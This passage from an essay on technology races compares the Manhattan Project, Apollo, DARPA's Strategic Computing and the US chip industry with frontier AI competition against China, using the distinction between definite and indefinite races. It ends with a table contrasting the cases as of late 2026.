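But none of the three government programmes ended because a rival had stopped. The Manhattan Project continued against another enemy, Apollo's budget began to fall while the Soviets were still competing, and Strategic Computing lost funding while Japan's project was still running. Rivalry explains the start of these programmes much better than their end. Richardson's equation cannot represent this difference, because its reaction term is equally strong whether the rival expands or cuts back.

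Funding can continue partly because a programme leaves behind trained staff and equipment that officials want to use, but the work may not keep its original pace. NASA turned a spare Moon rocket into the Skylab space station, and DARPA moved its computer researchers to a new programme with new goals. Skylab kept some of NASA's staff and rockets in use, but it didn't take anyone back to the Moon.

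Nobody can cancel a market, but demand can fall. When the internet boom collapsed, world chip sales fell from about $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001. Intel halved its capital expenditure, from $7.3 billion in 2001 to $3.7 billion in 2003, although no rival had stopped. It still began producing its next generation of chips in 2003, two years after the last, so the spending cut didn't immediately slow technical progress.

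Companies can also depend on a government more than is apparent from their sales. Thinking Machines made computers with thousands of processors, and in 1993 it and Intel together held about two-thirds of the commercial market for them. Critics attributed this to favouritism by DARPA, which had bought many of the machines. The official who had championed the machines lost his post that August, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy a year later.

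Governments can also restrict a market without being its main customer. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which left the Anglo-French airliner Concorde with few profitable routes. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. The ban didn't depend on any rival's actions, and it worked because it applied to every company that might have built or flown a supersonic airliner.

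### Races with and without a finish line

Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, divide races into definite and indefinite ones. A definite race has a clear finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins permanently, no matter who was ahead earlier. An indefinite race has no finish line. Each side wants to be ahead at every moment, and the side that is behind can still recover.

If a rival drops out of a race with a definite goal, the other side can slow down and still win. Suppose a country could reach its goal in four years at full speed or eight at half speed, and its rival would need five. The country has to hurry while its rival is competing, but if the rival stops for good, half speed is enough. It could also stop completely after reaching the goal, as the United States did after Apollo.

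An indefinite race has no set point at which the leader can stop, and a rival that has stopped can start again. The leader has to decide how large a lead is enough, which is much harder than confirming a Moon landing.

Prasad and Welch give the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. The later years of that race show that a single buyer doesn't always slow down when its rival does. From 1912 Germany put more of its money into its army and had little hope of matching the British fleet, but Britain's planned naval spending for 1914 still passed £50 million for the first time. British leaders still feared Germany, and Austria-Hungary and Italy were building battleships too.

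The Manhattan Project was a race to build the first bomb, a definite goal that the United States reached in July 1945. After 1949, the race became a contest between the United States and the Soviet Union over whose arsenal was stronger. This contest had no natural end, and both governments kept building for decades.

Prasad and Welch, writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, thought AI was an indefinite race. They wanted the United States to stay ahead continuously because they worried that even a brief Chinese lead might tempt Beijing to attack Taiwan. Other people treat AGI as a finish line because they think whoever builds it first will dominate permanently. If that is right, the United States could ease off when China stopped and still finish first. But there is no agreed test for AGI, so officials could disagree for years about whether anyone had built it. The company that built AGI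 would also have a product to sell, which the Moon programme did not.

### Where AI fits, and where the comparison fails

AI most closely resembles the chip industry, because customers and investors pay for most of it and companies' revenue would continue without a Chinese rival. If AI followed the same pattern, a widening American lead might end some federal support, while companies kept spending more and releasing better models.

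The comparison with chips leaves out the main reason to slow AI down, which is the risk of catastrophe. Faster chips posed no such risk, and there is little sign that chip executives in 1992 wanted to go slower but felt that competition from Japan prevented them. Some AI executives do say that their rivals prevent them from slowing down. The chip industry's behaviour after it pulled ahead therefore can't show how a company would act if it thought its next product might be extremely dangerous.

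The chip industry is also better evidence about a rival falling behind than about one stopping. Japanese companies continued to make chips, and South Korean and Taiwanese companies were catching up. Of the four rivals' efforts, only Germany's bomb programme clearly stopped while the other side was still at full effort, and that happened during a world war.

A handful of technology companies account for most of the present capital expenditure on AI, so a few boards could cut it sharply, as a government can. OpenAI also needs investors to cover its losses, which makes it more vulnerable than Intel was in the 1990s. Government could become a bigger customer. If Congress paid for the "Manhattan Project-like program" that its advisers proposed in 2024, officials could stop that programme more easily than they could stop a competitive market, but they could also more easily keep it going against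 a different rival.

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when three involve wars or the Cold War and each had several causes. Vietnam, deficit laws and the personal computer all affected spending at about the same time as the rival's position changed, so their effects are hard to separate from the effect of that change. The cases are also famous partly because of how they ended, so they may not be typical. The table compares them with AI as it stood in late 2026.

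| Case | Who paid | What happened to the rival | Spending | Technical pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | US government | Germany gave its bomb low priority from 1942, and the Allies were fairly sure by late 1944 | Continued until Japan surrendered | No slower until after August 1945 |
| Apollo | US government | The Soviet Union kept trying until 1974 | Fell from 1966, three years before the landing | Six landings by 1972, then none |
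| Government AI research | Mostly the US and Japanese governments | Japan's project ended in 1992 with disappointing results | Strategic Computing peaked in 1988 and ended in 1993, but its successor grew | Slow in general machine intelligence, better in speech and fast computers |
| American chips | Mostly private customers, with some federal research money | Japan lost its lead in 1992 but kept competing | Federal money for Sematech ended in 1996, while private investment rose | New generations every two years instead of three |
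| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Mostly customers and investors | China trails by about seven months and is still advancing | Rising quickly | Rising quickly, despite short pauses |
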